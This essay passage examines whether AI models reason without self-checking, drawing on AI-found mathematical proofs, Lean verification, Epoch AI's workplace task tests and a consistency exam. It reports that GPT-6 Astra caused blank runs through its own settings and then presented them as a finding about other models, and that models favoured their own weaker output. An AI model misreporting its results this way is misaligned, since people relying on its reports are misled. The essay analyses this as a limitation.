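A critic could instead require only that a reasoner be able to assess arguments, whoever made them, as Trouche's participants could. This requirement is more reasonable. To apply it to a model, we would test how well the model separates good arguments from bad ones in general. An unprompted fabrication would be weak evidence about this ability.

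### What AI has proved

The clearest evidence of how far models can get with long chains of inference comes from mathematics. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős expected the largest possible number of such pairs to grow only slightly faster than the number of points. The model found arrangements with many more pairs and proved that they had them. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026).

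In December an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026), the question depends on the difference between two ways spaces can be the same. They have the same topology if a reversible map between them is continuous in both directions. They are smoothly the same if some such map is also smooth in both directions. For example, the function y = x³ is smooth and reversible, but its inverse, the cube root, has a vertical tangent at zero, so the map is continuous in both directions but smooth in only one.

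The conjecture was that any space with the topology of the four-dimensional sphere is also smoothly the same as it. One counterexample is enough to refute this, but the proof has to rule out every possible map between the two spaces. Finding one map that isn't smooth in both directions, like y = x³, isn't enough, because a different map might work. Mathematicians instead use an invariant, a quantity that must agree for any two spaces that are smoothly the same, so if it differs, no map that is smooth in both directions exists.

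These results are hard to explain as recall, because nobody had published the answers. The model did build on earlier ideas, as mathematicians do. In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, Morrison (2026) recognized one of OpenAI's two routes to the result as part of a program Morrison had helped develop. These were not isolated successes. In October 2026, *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on mathematics and AI, ran a headline about a "deluge of 377 OpenAI proofs".

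### What a proof checker contributes

OpenAI published a version of its main Poincaré result in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Every step in a Lean proof must follow by fixed rules from definitions, axioms or earlier steps. Lean accepted the proof, which uses only the standard axioms and has no unchecked steps. People still need to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the conjecture, because Lean doesn't check whether a definition, such as that of a sphere, matches the usual one.

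GeekRadar explains that the Lean proof covers one counterexample, found by the route that uses a count of objects called monopoles. The proof does not cover the argument in OpenAI's papers that there are infinitely many such spheres, or the route that Morrison recognized. Morrison joked that without a Lean proof "maybe it is nonsense", and invited other mathematicians to have their AIs write one.

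So Lean very reliably rejects any step that doesn't follow, which critics say language models fail to do. A critic might say that the checker deserves the credit for the reasoning, because the model only produced guesses and the checker threw out the bad ones.

A checker can reject a wrong step, but it doesn't supply the right one. Random guessing would almost never produce a long proof for it to accept. Checking each step as it comes would help a great deal, since the model could replace an invalid step immediately, but it would still leave a harder problem. Most valid steps lead nowhere. From "x = 2" we can validly infer "x + 1 = 3", "x + 2 = 4" and so on without getting any closer to a theorem. Suppose that a proof needs 100 steps and that five valid moves are available at each one, only one of which leads towards the result. The number of possible paths is

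5¹⁰⁰ ≈ 8 × 10⁶⁹

and Lean would accept every step on all of them. Something has to choose the moves that are worth making. Real proofs are more forgiving than this example, since a theorem usually has many proofs, but searching without a sense of direction would still be hopeless.

Lean also shows that checking proofs and finding them can be separate abilities. Its core program can reliably check very long proofs but cannot find them. We should at least consider that the reverse might also be possible, and that a system could be good at finding proofs but poor at checking them.

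However, the mathematical results don't show that OpenAI's model proved the theorem without monitoring its work. A finished proof contains no record of earlier mistakes or how they were found, and the model may have found many of them itself. We can conclude only that it chose the right steps often enough to reach the theorem.

### Work without a checker

Models do worse on work that has no external check. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, has tested models on tasks from its own staff's jobs. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the design of its October round in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models each attempted 11 tasks once, without human help. The tasks included designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model had its own workspace and about as much context as a new employee would get. The models did best on well-defined tasks such as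 coding and data analysis, and worst on tasks that called for judgment.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives an example from that round. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs couldn't return any answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what those models could do.

GPT-6 Astra planned an experiment, ran it, collected the results and drew a conclusion, which takes many connected steps. It counted the failures correctly but missed that its own settings could have caused them. A scientist who sees that a fifth of the runs are blank should suspect the equipment before the subjects, and the experiment's setup contained the information needed to do so.

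Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% against that standard and Claude Fable 5.2 82%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's benchmark index. On research tasks, the models relied on their first attempts, reused existing ideas and struggled to identify the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work.

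That preference suggests why a model might stop at its first attempt. If a model reviews its work by the same standards it used to write it, it will miss the errors those standards caused. A model that rates crowded charts as informative will draw one and then give it a high mark. More rounds of review won't help if each round uses the same poor standard. An arithmetic slip is different, because a model can find it by doing the sum again.

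R&D World reports similar results from a study in which AI agents carried out research projects. The agents read the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote up the results without human help. But they struggled to recognize when an approach had failed, decide which hypothesis deserved a week of computing, and judge whether the paper was good enough to publish. The researchers had instructed the agents to review their own drafts using outside tools and a second agent.

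These results show that success on well-defined problems doesn't guarantee good judgment about one's own work, even in some of the strongest models available. Even combined with the mathematical results, they don't establish that models can reason without being able to monitor themselves. Epoch didn't test OpenAI's internal model, and designing a good experiment may require different reasoning from proving a theorem, as well as better monitoring. A proper test would measure reasoning and monitoring in one model on the same problems.

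### Getting easy questions right every time

Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam, released on November 24, 2026, tests whether models are consistent on easy questions. According to *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026), the questions cover school arithmetic, basic reading comprehension and simple logic puzzles. The exam asks each question repeatedly, and a model gets credit only if it is right every time. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, at 92.4%. When one right answer among the attempts was enough, the top 12 models all scored between 99.3% and 100%.

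The stricter score can make a small error rate look large. If a model has the same chance p of answering each question correctly, and its k attempts are independent, then

P(right every time) = pᵏ

With ten attempts per question, a model with a 99.2% chance of answering any question correctly on each attempt scores about 92%. A model that never fails on 92% of the questions but fails half the time on the rest would get about the same score, though it would be right on only 96% of attempts.

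Either way, the gap between the two scores is relevant to monitoring. Astra answered about 7% of the questions correctly on some attempts and wrongly on others, so unless it was guessing, it was able to answer them. Comparing several answers would help. If a model is right 90% of the time on a question and its errors are independent, the majority answer from five attempts is right 99% of the time. But this takes several runs, as semantic entropy does, and the exam doesn't measure whether a model could have detected the problem in a single run.

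Such slips are a serious fault by Marcus's standard of reliability, whatever their cause, but they are weak evidence that a model can't do arithmetic.

### Which kinds of reasoning require self-checking?

If reasoning means problem-solving, it doesn't matter what catches the errors, but on long problems something usually has to. LeCun's formula implies that a proof of 10,000 steps, with an error rate of 0.1% per step, would come out right about once in 22,000 attempts. A system that completes such proofs must have a much lower error rate or some way of correcting its mistakes. The model itself, a second copy of it, or the proof checker Lean could catch them. In each case the system as a whole solves the problem, and the model has helped to solve it, just as a mathematician has when a colleague finds the mistakes.

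Derivation doesn't require self-checking either. A student who hands in a correct proof without rereading it has still derived the result. Someone who accepts the Taking Condition will add that she must have taken each step to follow from the last, but she does that while writing the proof, not in a later review. A Lean proof is good evidence of derivation in one respect, because its conclusion depends on its steps, and Lean will reject the proof if we remove a lemma that the rest of it needs. But to test whether the model reached its conclusion through those steps, we would have to alter one while the model was still working.

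The critics' premise is most convincing if reasoning means responding to reasons. A system that could never respond to a reason to doubt itself would lack a large part of reasoning in this sense. GPT-6 Astra ignored one such reason when it blamed other models for its own settings. But models do respond to others, such as a clause that their answer fails to satisfy or a mistake that a user points out. Reasoning in this sense comes in degrees and can be much better in one subject than another. A model may respond well to a gap in a proof but hardly at all to signs that it has invented a reference.
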